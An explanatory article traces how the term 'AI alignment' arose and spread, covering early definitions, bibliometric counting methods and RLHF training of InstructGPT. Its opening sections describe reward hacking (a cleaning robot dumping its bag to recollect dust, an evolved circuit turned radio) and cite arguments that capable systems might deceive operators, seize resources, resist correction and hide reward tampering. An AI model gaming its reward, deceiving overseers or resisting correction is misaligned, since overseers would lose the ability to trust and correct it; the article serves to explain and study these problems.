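# How the term AI alignment spread into ethics, blockchain and compliance research

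## Where the term came from and what it first meant

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the goals its makers intend. The problem is older than its name, which came from researchers in the mid-2010s who worried about very capable future systems. Others have since used the term for language model training, ethical design, tamper-proof record keeping and regulatory compliance.

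### The technical problem

A program that chooses its own actions needs a way to rank outcomes. Its designers give it an objective, which is a rule that scores each outcome, and the program searches for actions that score well. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the score is a series of numbers called reward. Designers often want something that is hard to measure. For example, they may want a clean house but have a sensor that can only register dust going into a bag, so they score the dust as a proxy for cleanliness.

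Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each gram of dust it picks up, in a room that starts with 50 grams on the floor. The owner wants a clean floor, but the reward counts dust collected. As long as dust only moves from the floor to the bag, the robot earns the most points by cleaning the whole floor. But if it can empty its bag onto the carpet, it can collect the same dust again. A robot that cleans the room and then empties its bag, ten times over, earns 500 points and leaves all 50 grams on the floor. That is ten times the score for cleaning the room once. The robot has not malfunctioned. It learned by trial and error to do what earns points, and the fault is in how the points are awarded.

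Laboratory systems have done the same kind of thing. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that mutates candidate designs and keeps the high scorers) to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. This met the requirements of the task, but the circuit would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers. A test on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution, because there would have been no stray signals to pick up.

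Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, stated the problem in general form in 2014. When a system optimises over a set of variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. If people care about one of those omitted variables, they may hate the solution. Russell compared this to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for.

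The owner of a vacuum cleaner can fix its objective when it goes wrong, but Soares and Fallenstein were writing about superintelligent systems, meaning systems smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so such a system would by default have incentives to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist their attempts to change it. Penalties might not help, because an agent that loses points for tampering with its reward has a reason to hide the tampering until nobody can stop it.

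Better ways of writing objectives would solve only part of this. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) point out that most work attributes the problem to reward functions being an unintuitive way to express what one wants. They put more weight on the gap between the behaviour people expect from an agent and the behaviour their stated objective produces. The owner of the dust-collecting robot could write the rule down perfectly well, but never considered that a robot might empty its own bag.

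### Aligned with what?

"Aligned", like "parallel", describes a relation, so "this system is aligned" is incomplete without saying what is aligned and with what. The thing being aligned might be a system's behaviour, the goals it picked up in training, the objective its designers wrote, or the consequences of running it. The alignment target, which is what that thing is supposed to agree with, might be an instruction, an operator's wishes, a user's interests, a moral theory or a statute.

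How an AI system should behave depends on what it is meant to align with. In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Hu (2026) distinguishes between doing what people really intend, what they really prefer, what would be in their best interest and what is morally right. One of Hu's examples is sycophancy, or telling users what they like to hear. A user may prefer to hear praise for a bad business plan, but that praise may lead them to lose a lot of money. The term "value alignment" refers to agreement between a system's behaviour or goals and human values. It leaves the target especially open because it does not specify whose values count or how to find out what they are. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 research articles, found that computer scientists often use the term without much precision.

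### The term up to 2018

The term "value alignment" was in print by 2002. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the principal-agent problem in economics, where one party delegates a task to another whose aims differ. They added the difficulty that a user and a technological artefact frame the task differently, because the artefact can perceive and do only a few things. They identified conditions necessary for trust between the two and proved by construction that it is always possible to create those conditions. The paper appeared in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, a symposium collection that also includes work on safe reinforcement learning and on an adaptive driver's aid for cars. Superintelligence does not appear in its abstract. Few people took up the paper, and a count made after 2020 found eighteen citations. Russell may have known the phrase from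 the paper, but nobody has produced evidence that he did.

Russell's own use of the term dates from November 2014, in "Of Myths and Moonshine". The website Edge had invited replies to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay it published on 14 November, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared fears of an AI takeover to religious mythology. Russell's reply warned that a system's utility function, the formal statement of what it should maximise, might not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down. He wanted the field to stop aiming at pure intelligence and to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He also wrote that researchers would have to solve the value alignment problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that operate around people. One of the founding texts therefore already applied the term to quite ordinary machines,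 which matters for the later argument about drift.

A few weeks later, on 23 December, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, released the report by Soares and Fallenstein, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The report uses "aligned" to describe "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". The copy now on MIRI's site cites papers from 2015, so someone revised it after the release, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, traced the definition to a copy that the Internet Archive saved on 3 January 2015. Soares and Fallenstein broke the task into making an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

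It is uncertain who borrowed the term from whom. In one reconstruction, MIRI's staff picked it up from Russell's essay. According to a later account from MIRI's side, the institute and Russell coordinated on the term because MIRI wanted to replace its older label, "Friendly AI", which made the whole problem sound like a matter of instilling nice values. According to the same account, MIRI and Russell turned out to mean different things by the new term. The dates are close enough together to fit either story.

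*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, put Russell's version into mathematical form. It defined the value alignment problem as a game with two players, a human and a robot. The alignment target is the one human's reward function, which only that human knows at the start. Because both players receive the human's reward, the robot does best by learning what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it.

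Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was lecturing on "AI alignment" by 2016. Christiano had been writing about "AI control", following the usage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and dated his switch to "alignment" to 2017. He switched after an email discussion in which Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to "control" and suggested "alignment" for what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, the one between developers and the AI they build. Shapiro and Shachter had started from the principal-agent problem fifteen years earlier, but apparently no one in the discussion noticed. Some histories have Christiano using the term in 2016, which may be correct, since he recalled in 2018 that he had earlier used "the alignment problem" for a different problem, how to build systems that share human preferences.

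Christiano published the definition he settled on in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* on 7 April 2018. An AI called A is aligned with an operator called H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H would rather have oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. More knowledge would make A a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Working out what H ought to want is a separate problem, as is locking an untrustworthy AI in a secure box, which belongs to control. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, since nobody knew quite what it means for a machine to try, or how to spell out what H wants. By the time of an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he was using the more specific name "intent alignment".

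Two days after that essay, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the first issue of the *Alignment Newsletter* to himself and one test recipient. A year later it had 889 subscribers, according to *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* (Shah, 2019). A website for technical research was announced in a test version, as the Alignment Forum, on 10 July 2018 and fully launched as the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018), the lead developer's launch-day post, gives the same launch date. Both the newsletter and the website had "alignment" in their names, but people in the field did not agree on what the word covered.

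### Was it ever narrow?

The disagreement surfaced in the comments on Christiano's essay and resumed in February 2023 under another writer's post about terminology. Wei Dai, an independent researcher and longtime participant in these forums, argued that "AI alignment" had begun as a broad term and that Christiano had given it a new, narrower meaning, probably without intending to. Dai's main evidence was *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a page on Arbital, a site Yudkowsky used to explain the field. The page defines the subject as the research topic of how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Its "AI alignment theory" includes even the debate over how fast an AI might gain in capability, and Russell's value alignment problem is the primary part of the subject but not all of it.

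Yudkowsky began the page on 26 March 2015, but the surviving text was updated on 27 January 2017. Dai could not find the 2015 wording and offered a screenshot from January 2017. The broad definition is therefore older than Christiano's 2018 essay, though it may not go back to 2015. Christiano at first thought the page was much later than his own usage, but he admitted the error once the dates were clear.

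He still thought the definition was "extremely bad". Many people believe their work helps AI produce good outcomes, and under this definition they all work on alignment. It covers efforts to spread the benefits of AI more fairly, and it also covers AI ethics research and ordinary work on making systems more capable, whenever these improve the odds of a good outcome. He wrote that people who define the word this way "cannot complain about linguistic drift" when others apply it to anything at all. In the earlier exchange, he had asked whether the Arbital sense covers making an AI better at predicting the world, and added in the same comment that a definition that fails to separate alignment from capability would be a non-starter. Dai replied that it did cover such work, at least for certain important kinds of prediction.

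Dai favoured a broad definition, limited to problems that AI makes much worse and problems that AI did not cause but that the design of AI systems might best relieve. Dai worried about how the narrow sense would affect priorities. An AI could be trying hard to do what people want and still corrupt their values, for instance by giving them power faster than their moral judgement can develop, or by producing arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Under intent alignment, such failures count as problems of competence, and a reader may conclude that they are less pressing. Christiano partly agreed. He said that nobody should use a definition to rank research topics, and that he should not have written in the essay that the problems he was leaving out were much less urgent.

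Christiano argued that people had used the term narrowly in practice, whatever the Arbital page said. The word was meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, and Yudkowsky does explain it on the same page by comparing it to aiming a rocket once it is built. Nearly all the topics listed under the term on Arbital were also problems of intent alignment, and Yudkowsky's 2016 talk had a slide about the difficulty of pointing AIs "in an intuitively intended direction". Christiano thought MIRI's 2014 definition was basically the same as his own.

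That last claim is doubtful. A system that faithfully tries to carry out a murderous operator's wishes is aligned with that operator by Christiano's definition, but it is not aligned by MIRI's, because its goals are not beneficial. A well-meaning system that keeps making mistakes also meets Christiano's definition, though it arguably doesn't pursue anything "reliably". Christiano's own writing gave Dai further evidence. *AI alignment topics*, Christiano's undated note for people seeking research funding, defines the term as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is much closer to Arbital's definition than to the apples and oranges example. On the available record, Dai is right that broad uses came early, and Christiano is right that the broadest of them does not mark off a field of research. Both can be true because people do adopt definitions that would cover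 nearly everything and then keep working on the few problems they had in mind.

The impression that "alignment" was once a narrow term also comes partly from its contrast with "AI safety". In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a founding research director of Britain's AI Security Institute recalls that people worried about human extinction took up "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain respectability by sharing a label with work on things like self-driving cars that do not crash. As "safety" widened, "alignment" became the more specific term, a point the director's 2021 doctoral thesis also makes. More recently, a researcher told the director that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The director thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

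Anyone who regrets the loss of the term's original meaning has to specify which text they mean. If it is the Arbital page, Christiano's objection applies and hardly any later use counts as a departure. If it is intent alignment, that definition dates only from April 2018, and Christiano introduced it as "significantly narrower" than some others. Russell's essay is older, but it also applied the term to unintelligent machines, so it doesn't support the idea that the term once referred only to superintelligence. However, from Shapiro and Shachter to Christiano, alignment consistently meant matching an artificial agent's goals or conduct to something people want or value. Even Yudkowsky, whose definition was the broadest, used the image of a machine that somebody has to point. Work that uses "AI alignment" without addressing any AI system's goals or conduct departs from this shared meaning,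 though it may still be useful.

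## How the spread of a term is measured

Measuring how far the term "AI alignment" has spread requires counting the publications that use it and working out what their authors mean by it. Both tasks belong to bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications through their words, authors, venues and citations. The methods are fairly simple, but the choice of what to search for and where can change the result by a factor of more than a hundred.

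### Counting the bare word

The easiest method is to count uses of the word "alignment" itself. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, did this in July 2025 after an email invited papers for a special track on AI alignment at the AAAI 2026 conference. For *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he looked up how many hits the word had among research publications on Google in each five-year period since 1970. He did the same for "results", a word that appears in all kinds of papers, to check for growth in publishing as a whole. The last column below divides the "alignment" count by the "results" count (Liberman's own column does the reverse).

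| Years | Hits for "alignment" | Hits for "results" | "Alignment" per "results" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 207,000 | 362,000 | 0.57 |
| 2000–2004 | 644,000 | 799,000 | 0.81 |
| 2005–2009 | 1,080,000 | 856,000 | 1.26 |
| 2010–2014 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 1.61 |
| 2015–2019 | 1,200,000 | 1,260,000 | 0.95 |
| 2020–2024 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 0.54 |

By this measure, use of the word rose almost continuously from about 0.1 in the early 1970s to 1.6 in 2010–2014. It then fell by two-thirds over ten years, as AI alignment got its name and became a field of research.

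This is because other fields had the word "alignment" first and use it far more. In genetics, an alignment is a set of DNA or protein sequences written in rows and stretched so that matching symbols fall into the same columns, as *Syntax, Parsing and Production of Natural Language* explains. In translation research, sentence alignment means pairing each sentence of a text with its counterpart in another language. The pairs in *A Large Parallel Corpus of Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2019) were at least 98% correct for every combination of languages in a hand-checked sample of 400 sentences. Managers use the word for agreement with a plan or with each other. One reader of Liberman's post, who works in tech, recalled raising a concern with a manager and being told, "I am totally aligned with you".

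The AI sense is too small to see in these counts. Even 10,000 papers on AI alignment would make up only about 1% of the hits for 2020–2024, so the fall in the table doesn't show whether that sense was growing. The counts are also rough. Hits for "results" dropped by 11% between 2005–2009 and 2010–2014, although researchers were publishing more, so the search engine's estimates are probably inaccurate. If that count had stayed level, the peak would have been 1.4 instead of 1.6.

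Different papers also use the same invented name for different things. According to *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026), 148 paper records use the name PRISM, across 92 of the 200 topics in the study. The name refers to a family of information measures, a model of physical space and a set of safety measures, among other things.

Even a search for both "AI" and "alignment" can return papers about other kinds of alignment. In *Bibliometric Visualisation of AI Research in Arab Countries (2013–2025)*, Mutar, Hameed and colleagues (2026) call for a region's research policy to be in "alignment with strategic national visions". The search would return their paper because its abstract contains both words.

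### From a search string to a set of papers

Bibliometric studies therefore usually search a curated database for phrases, then read the results to remove irrelevant ones. The choice of database considerably affects what they count. The two most common, Scopus and Web of Science, index journals and conference proceedings. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched both and acknowledges that this left out the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints (papers posted online before peer review). *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) instead based its main analysis on 2,138 posts from the forum and 707 preprints. The two surveys cover related subjects, but much of the material counted in one was missing from the other.

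After choosing a database, researchers write a search string, a list of terms joined by AND, OR and NOT. Echchoayeby, Abbaoui and colleagues (2026) give a full example from education research in *Vocabulary Without Infrastructure*. They wanted to know whether explainability and equity had become part of the work on AI-based personalised learning or only part of its vocabulary. Their string has three lists of terms, for AI methods, personalised learning and responsible AI, and a record had to contain at least one term from each list in its title, abstract or keywords.

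On 17 March 2026 the search string returned 2,052 records from Scopus and 791 from Web of Science. Limits on date, language and document type cut the total from 2,843 to 1,957. The team then removed 572 duplicates, two retracted papers and 12 papers with a 2026 date, which left 1,371. They checked a random sample of 30 of these and judged four irrelevant and five borderline. Four in 30 is 13.3%, but the sample is so small that the true share of irrelevant papers could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

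The usual measures of a search are precision, the share of retrieved papers that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant papers that the search retrieves. Let TP (true positives) be the number of relevant papers retrieved, FP (false positives) the number of irrelevant papers retrieved, and FN (false negatives) the number of relevant papers missed. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

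A broader string tends to raise recall and lower precision, and a narrower one does the reverse.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, the review of 172 articles by McKinlay and colleagues, shows how low precision can be even with a careful string. Their main search asked Scopus for "value align\*", "alignment problem\*", "value-based reasoning" or "human preference\*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, together with a term for AI. It rejected records that mentioned genomes, protein sequences, time series, knowledge graphs or "SINS", presumably the inertial navigation systems that operators have to align before use. A filter kept only computer science. With two supplementary searches, this returned 734 papers, and 128 of them survived the initial screening of titles, abstracts and full texts:

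precision = 128 / 734 ≈ 17%

(The itemised results of the three searches add up to 726, which makes almost no difference.)

This figure underestimates how often the phrases carried the AI sense. To be included, a paper had to offer some definition of value alignment and discuss the challenge of achieving it. The team therefore excluded papers that addressed the right problem but took the term for granted, along with any paper they could not obtain. One of the supplementary searches looked for virtue ethics and the social contract, so its 138 hits did not have to mention alignment. The main search returned 535 papers. Of these, 162 (30%) passed the check of titles and abstracts, which was roughly a test of whether a paper was about building human values or preferences into technology, and 90 (17%) also passed the check of the full text. Precision for the AI sense alone is probably nearer to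 30% than to 17%, and it could be higher than 30%, but the review did not measure it.

Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the papers that a search missed. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, could measure it for a different task, predicting which research topics would surge, because they had followed all 223 topics. Their rule flagged 71 of them in 2022. Of those, 19 surged, as did 11 topics that the rule had not flagged, so precision was 27% (19/71) and recall was 63% (19/30). McKinlay and colleagues looked for the papers their searches had missed in the bibliographies of the papers they had kept. They inspected 75 more papers and accepted 44, so their searches had found 128 of the 172 relevant papers in their final set. Recall was therefore at most 74%, and lower if other relevant papers were also missing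 from the bibliographies.

The next step after collecting the papers is to separate the senses of the term. McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers broadly agreed on what value alignment is for, but that their definitions, where they gave any, were "diverse and often shallow". Some treated it as coordinating objective functions, probably influenced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game. Others named a broad goal without saying how to reach it, and one group defined it through preferences among norms. Definitions in the wider literature are probably worse, since the screening had already excluded papers that made no attempt to explain the term. Genetics papers are easy to tell from AI papers, but if researchers never say what a system is supposed to align with, even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether they mean the original technical problem or something else.

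A narrower search string can reduce some of this reading. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, adjusted their queries until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. For value alignment, they searched for "value alignment" or "alignment problem", together with "artificial" and "ethics". This excludes most genetics papers, but it also excludes technical work that never mentions ethics. And because every result mentions ethics, the results cannot show whether alignment has moved into ethics. Echchoayeby and colleagues note the same limit in their study. Every paper they retrieved contains a term from responsible AI, so they cannot tell how common such terms are in the field as a whole. The same limit applies to any search that pairs alignment with another subject, such as blockchain.

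Search strings also go out of date. *A genealogy of AI safety* dates the last milestone for reward modelling (training a model to predict what people will rate highly) to 2017. Researchers kept publishing such work until at least 2025, but under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that uses those predictions. Anyone still searching for "reward modelling" would find a smaller share of the work each year and might conclude that it had stopped.

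Searching by citations can find relevant work that goes by another name. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) started from three summaries of progress in AI safety, then looked for citation-based clusters with many relevant papers. Someone still has to judge which clusters belong.

### Correcting for the growth of all publishing

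Most published growth figures are for "AI safety", which overlaps with alignment but isn't the same, and nearly all of them show an increase. Juric and colleagues, whose data end in 2019, found a significant increase since 2015. Most of it came from work on interpretability and explainable AI, while value alignment was a small but growing topic. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found increasing growth since 2016. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and analysed 608 publications. Ten date from 2017 and 198 from 2024, and almost 82% appeared between 2021 and June 2025.

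However, nearly every topic in AI grew over those years. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers 13 leading conferences, shows that publication sped up after 2015 in all five of its subfields. A rise beginning in 2015 or 2016 would therefore be expected for almost any AI topic. Tracking the topic's share of all papers in the same venues each year corrects for this general growth.

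Azmi and colleagues don't report their count as a share of all AI papers, but it can be compared with the field's growth. Their annual count grew about 20-fold between 2017 and 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 2,445 papers accepted at five major AI conferences in 2017 and 14,399 in 2024, about a sixfold increase. Dividing the first increase by the second leaves a rise of a little over threefold. The two counts come from different sources, so the result is rough, but it suggests that most of the increase in Azmi and colleagues' count came from the growth of AI research in general.

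*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis of three of those conferences, takes both numbers from the same venues. A language model classified every accepted paper by subject, using its title and abstract. Safety papers went from 9 of 2,701 in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. The count rose 111-fold and the share 25-fold, from 0.3% to 8.3%. This is strong growth even after the correction, but the multiple depends heavily on the small 2019 count. If the classifier had missed five safety papers that year, the share would have grown about 16-fold.

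The size of the field depends even more on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown, trained a classifier on a deliberately very broad definition of AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312%, while safety remained at about 2% of AI research. The yearly counts in Azmi and colleagues' table add up to 266 publications for the same six years. ETO's count is about 170 times as large, though both are meant to describe AI safety. Growth also varies by country. ETO's *AI safety* reports that the number of articles with American authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the number with Chinese authors grew by 365%.

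A search that includes "align" can still count papers that aren't about alignment. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh combined terms for AI with "safe\*", "robust\*" or "align\*", added terms for the stages of a system's life, and retrieved 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from well-known works, and kept 383 in all. The largest group of these dealt with noise and outliers in data, a problem for almost any statistical model. Their growth curve is a good guide to technical safety work in a broad sense, but it doesn't measure the spread of the word "alignment".

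Kirchner and colleagues come closest to counting alignment research itself. On the AI Alignment Forum and the field's main preprint server, they found fewer than 20 articles from 2017 and more than 400 from 2022. Some of this increase comes from the forum, which opened in 2018. The number of preprints at first appeared to drop sharply after 2019. The team suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier on the papers they had and used it to look for more. With these added, the number of preprints rose about as fast as the number of forum posts, so the apparent drop was due to missing papers. The classifier was only fairly good, scoring 0.75 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

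Nobody appears to have published a count of the phrase "AI alignment" across disciplines. Kirchner and colleagues' sample ends in 2022 and comes from places where people who consider themselves alignment researchers publish, so it would miss most uses in law, business or information systems. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 457 papers under "alignment training", but only from machine learning conferences. A proper count would not be very hard to do. It would need the number of papers with the phrase for each year and discipline, the total number of papers in each, and a hand-checked sample to show which sense is meant. Until someone does this, individual papers and reviews can show that ethicists or compliance researchers use the term, but not how common this is.

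### Shared keywords and shared citations

Even a perfect count of a term's use can't show whether a field that adopts the term also draws on the research behind it, but bibliometric maps can help. In a co-word map, each point is a keyword, and a line joins two keywords if they appear in the same paper. In a co-citation map, each point is an older work, and a line joins two works if a later paper cites both. Software then groups the points that have many lines between them. If a field has borrowed only the vocabulary, the borrowed terms should appear in its co-word map, but the works they came from should be missing from its co-citation map.

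Echchoayeby and colleagues ran this comparison on their 1,371 papers. The co-word map has 88 keywords, and its three largest groups contain ethics and equity terms (20 keywords), applied AI terms (18) and technical terms (18). The team measured the connection between two groups by its density, which is the number of lines between them divided by the number of possible pairs. The ethics and technical groups connect to the applied group at similar densities, 0.20 and 0.21. They connect to each other at a density of only 0.11, which means that about 41 of the 360 possible pairs (20 × 18) have a line.

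The team reports that three foundational works on responsible AI in education, by Baker and Hawn, Khosravi and colleagues, and Holmes and colleagues, are missing from the 37 works in the co-citation map. A core of 79 of the 859 venues publishes about a third of the papers, and none of those 79 specialises in fair or explainable AI in education. The team concludes that the field has adopted the language of responsible AI without the citations, venues and collaborations that would support it.

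The comparison is a good idea, but the evidence in this example is weaker than the conclusion suggests. One of the three missing works is probably on the map under its last author's name. The software labelled several works this way, and the map includes a work on explainable AI in education under Gašević, the last author of the paper by Khosravi and colleagues. That work is among the five best connected on the map. A paper on the ethics of AI in schools is also the most central work in one of the groups. The lack of a specialist journal is weak evidence too, because 854 of the 1,371 papers date from 2025 and journals take years to set up.

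The co-word map also does not separate the groups sharply. Their modularity, a score for how cleanly a network divides, is about 0.16, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.3. "Personalised learning" is in the ethics group and "personalized learning" is in the applied group only because of their spelling. The gap between 0.11 and 0.21 remained when the team resampled the lines 1,000 times, but resampling cannot correct for keywords placed in the wrong group.

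The same comparison would suit "AI alignment". If papers on compliance or record keeping used the term and also cited work on how AI systems acquire goals, the term probably spread together with the original problem. If they shared the keyword but none of the references, researchers may have relabelled existing work without changing its question, method or claims. They may also have invented the term independently, just as Shapiro and Shachter's use of "value alignment" in 2002 may have had no influence on Russell's. Co-authorship networks, which researchers have drawn for AI safety and AI ethics, add evidence about who works with whom. But citation maps can't show whether an author who cites Christiano's definition goes on to use the term in a quite different sense, so someone has to read the paper to find out.

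## How alignment became a name for training language models

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a new family of language models, the default for software developers who used its models. In the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike called this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way, followed in November and reached a mass audience.

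A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. OpenAI built InstructGPT on GPT-3, which had learned to do this mostly from internet text and didn't reliably follow instructions. Users had to write text that GPT-3 would continue in a useful way. David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI Security Institute, gives an example in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. After the lines "Strawberry -> Fraise" and "Orange -> Orange", GPT-3 would complete "Apple ->" with "Pomme". But when OpenAI's researchers just asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

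### Learning from comparisons

The method behind this change is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers used it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors.

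The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers from best to worst, four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* that rankings are useful because people often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, and because they find it hard to agree on a scale for scoring answers one by one.

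The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the estimated probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Each comparison produces a loss, a number that training reduces:

loss = −ln P(the answer the person chose)

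Xiao and Zhu use the example of a user who asks how to live a more environmentally friendly life. Suppose answer A recommends an electric car or a bicycle and scores 2, while answer B recommends going off-grid and scores 1. The formula gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor preferred A and 1.31 if the contractor preferred B, in which case training moves the scores closer together. The result depends only on the gap between the scores, so 12 and 11 would give the same result. If 73% of contractors prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 1.

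In the last step, the reward model takes the contractors' place. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This has the same weakness as rewarding a cleaning robot for each gram of dust. The reward model only approximates the contractors' judgement, so the language model may find answers that score well but that the contractors would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned to imitate the example answers:

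adjusted reward = r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If it is small, optimisation can make the model almost always give an answer that only a majority of contractors prefer. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the imitating model gave each half the time, and 73% of contractors prefer A, which corresponds to a score one point higher than B's. If β is 0.2, the average adjusted reward is highest when the odds of A over B are e^(1/0.2), or about 148 to 1, so the model gives A 99% of the time. In its announcement, OpenAI warned that aligning a model to the average contractor's preference may be undesirable, for instance when a text disproportionately affects a minority group.

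### What OpenAI meant by "aligned"

In their abstract, Ouyang and colleagues write that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful outputs, and so "these models are not aligned with their users." They also call the training objective misaligned, because predicting the next word of a webpage differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their complaint about outputs covers almost anything a user might dislike, while their point about the objective is close to the original technical problem, in which the measure designers use to score a system differs from what they want it to do.

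The team called the definition of alignment "a vague and confusing topic". They started with the user's intentions as the alignment target, then for practical purposes used three criteria from earlier work, under which an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty and harmlessness were hard to measure. Honesty depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs, but nobody could determine those beliefs, so the team measured whether the statements were true. They also stopped asking contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, because contractors had to guess too much about how people would use the output. The team came to measure alignment mainly by how often contractors preferred one model's output to another's.

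By that measure, the training worked well. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where answers should have used only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

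InstructGPT's toxicity results show how the targets can conflict. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. A model that writes abuse on request does what its user intends but isn't harmless. The team had prioritised helpfulness during training but asked contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the same output could count as aligned at one stage and misaligned at the other.

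Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about whose preferences they used. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. In their paper, the researchers explicitly deny that the result is alignment with "human values" in any broader sense.

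The InstructGPT paper also makes a commercial case for alignment. Training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the team concluded that spending more on alignment would be more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the tasks their customers cared about. An essay on the website Reboot treats this kind of result as a reason for suspicion, arguing that alignment researchers are in practice solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for". This fairly describes InstructGPT, but work that improves a product can also address the technical problem of alignment. Ouyang and colleagues hoped that RLHF would become a component of methods for aligning superhuman systems, though they admitted that their experiments didn't involve the problems specific to such systems.

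Textbooks have since adopted the broad usage. Xiao and Zhu, who posted their book in January 2025 and revised it in October 2026, devote a chapter to alignment. They note the word's older sense in translation research and define the newer one as "the process of aligning model outputs with human expectations". Their book divides the development of a language model into a pre-training stage and an alignment stage. It also treats prompting as a form of alignment that needs no training, so in this usage a user who rewrites a question to get a better answer is aligning the model.

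This definition doesn't depend on what a system is trying to do. Christiano counted the assistant in his apples and oranges example as aligned, but by the textbook's definition it is not, because the person expected oranges. Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper with 19 others, and its abstract already treats untruthful outputs as a failure of alignment, whether or not the model was trying to be truthful.

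### Doing and wanting

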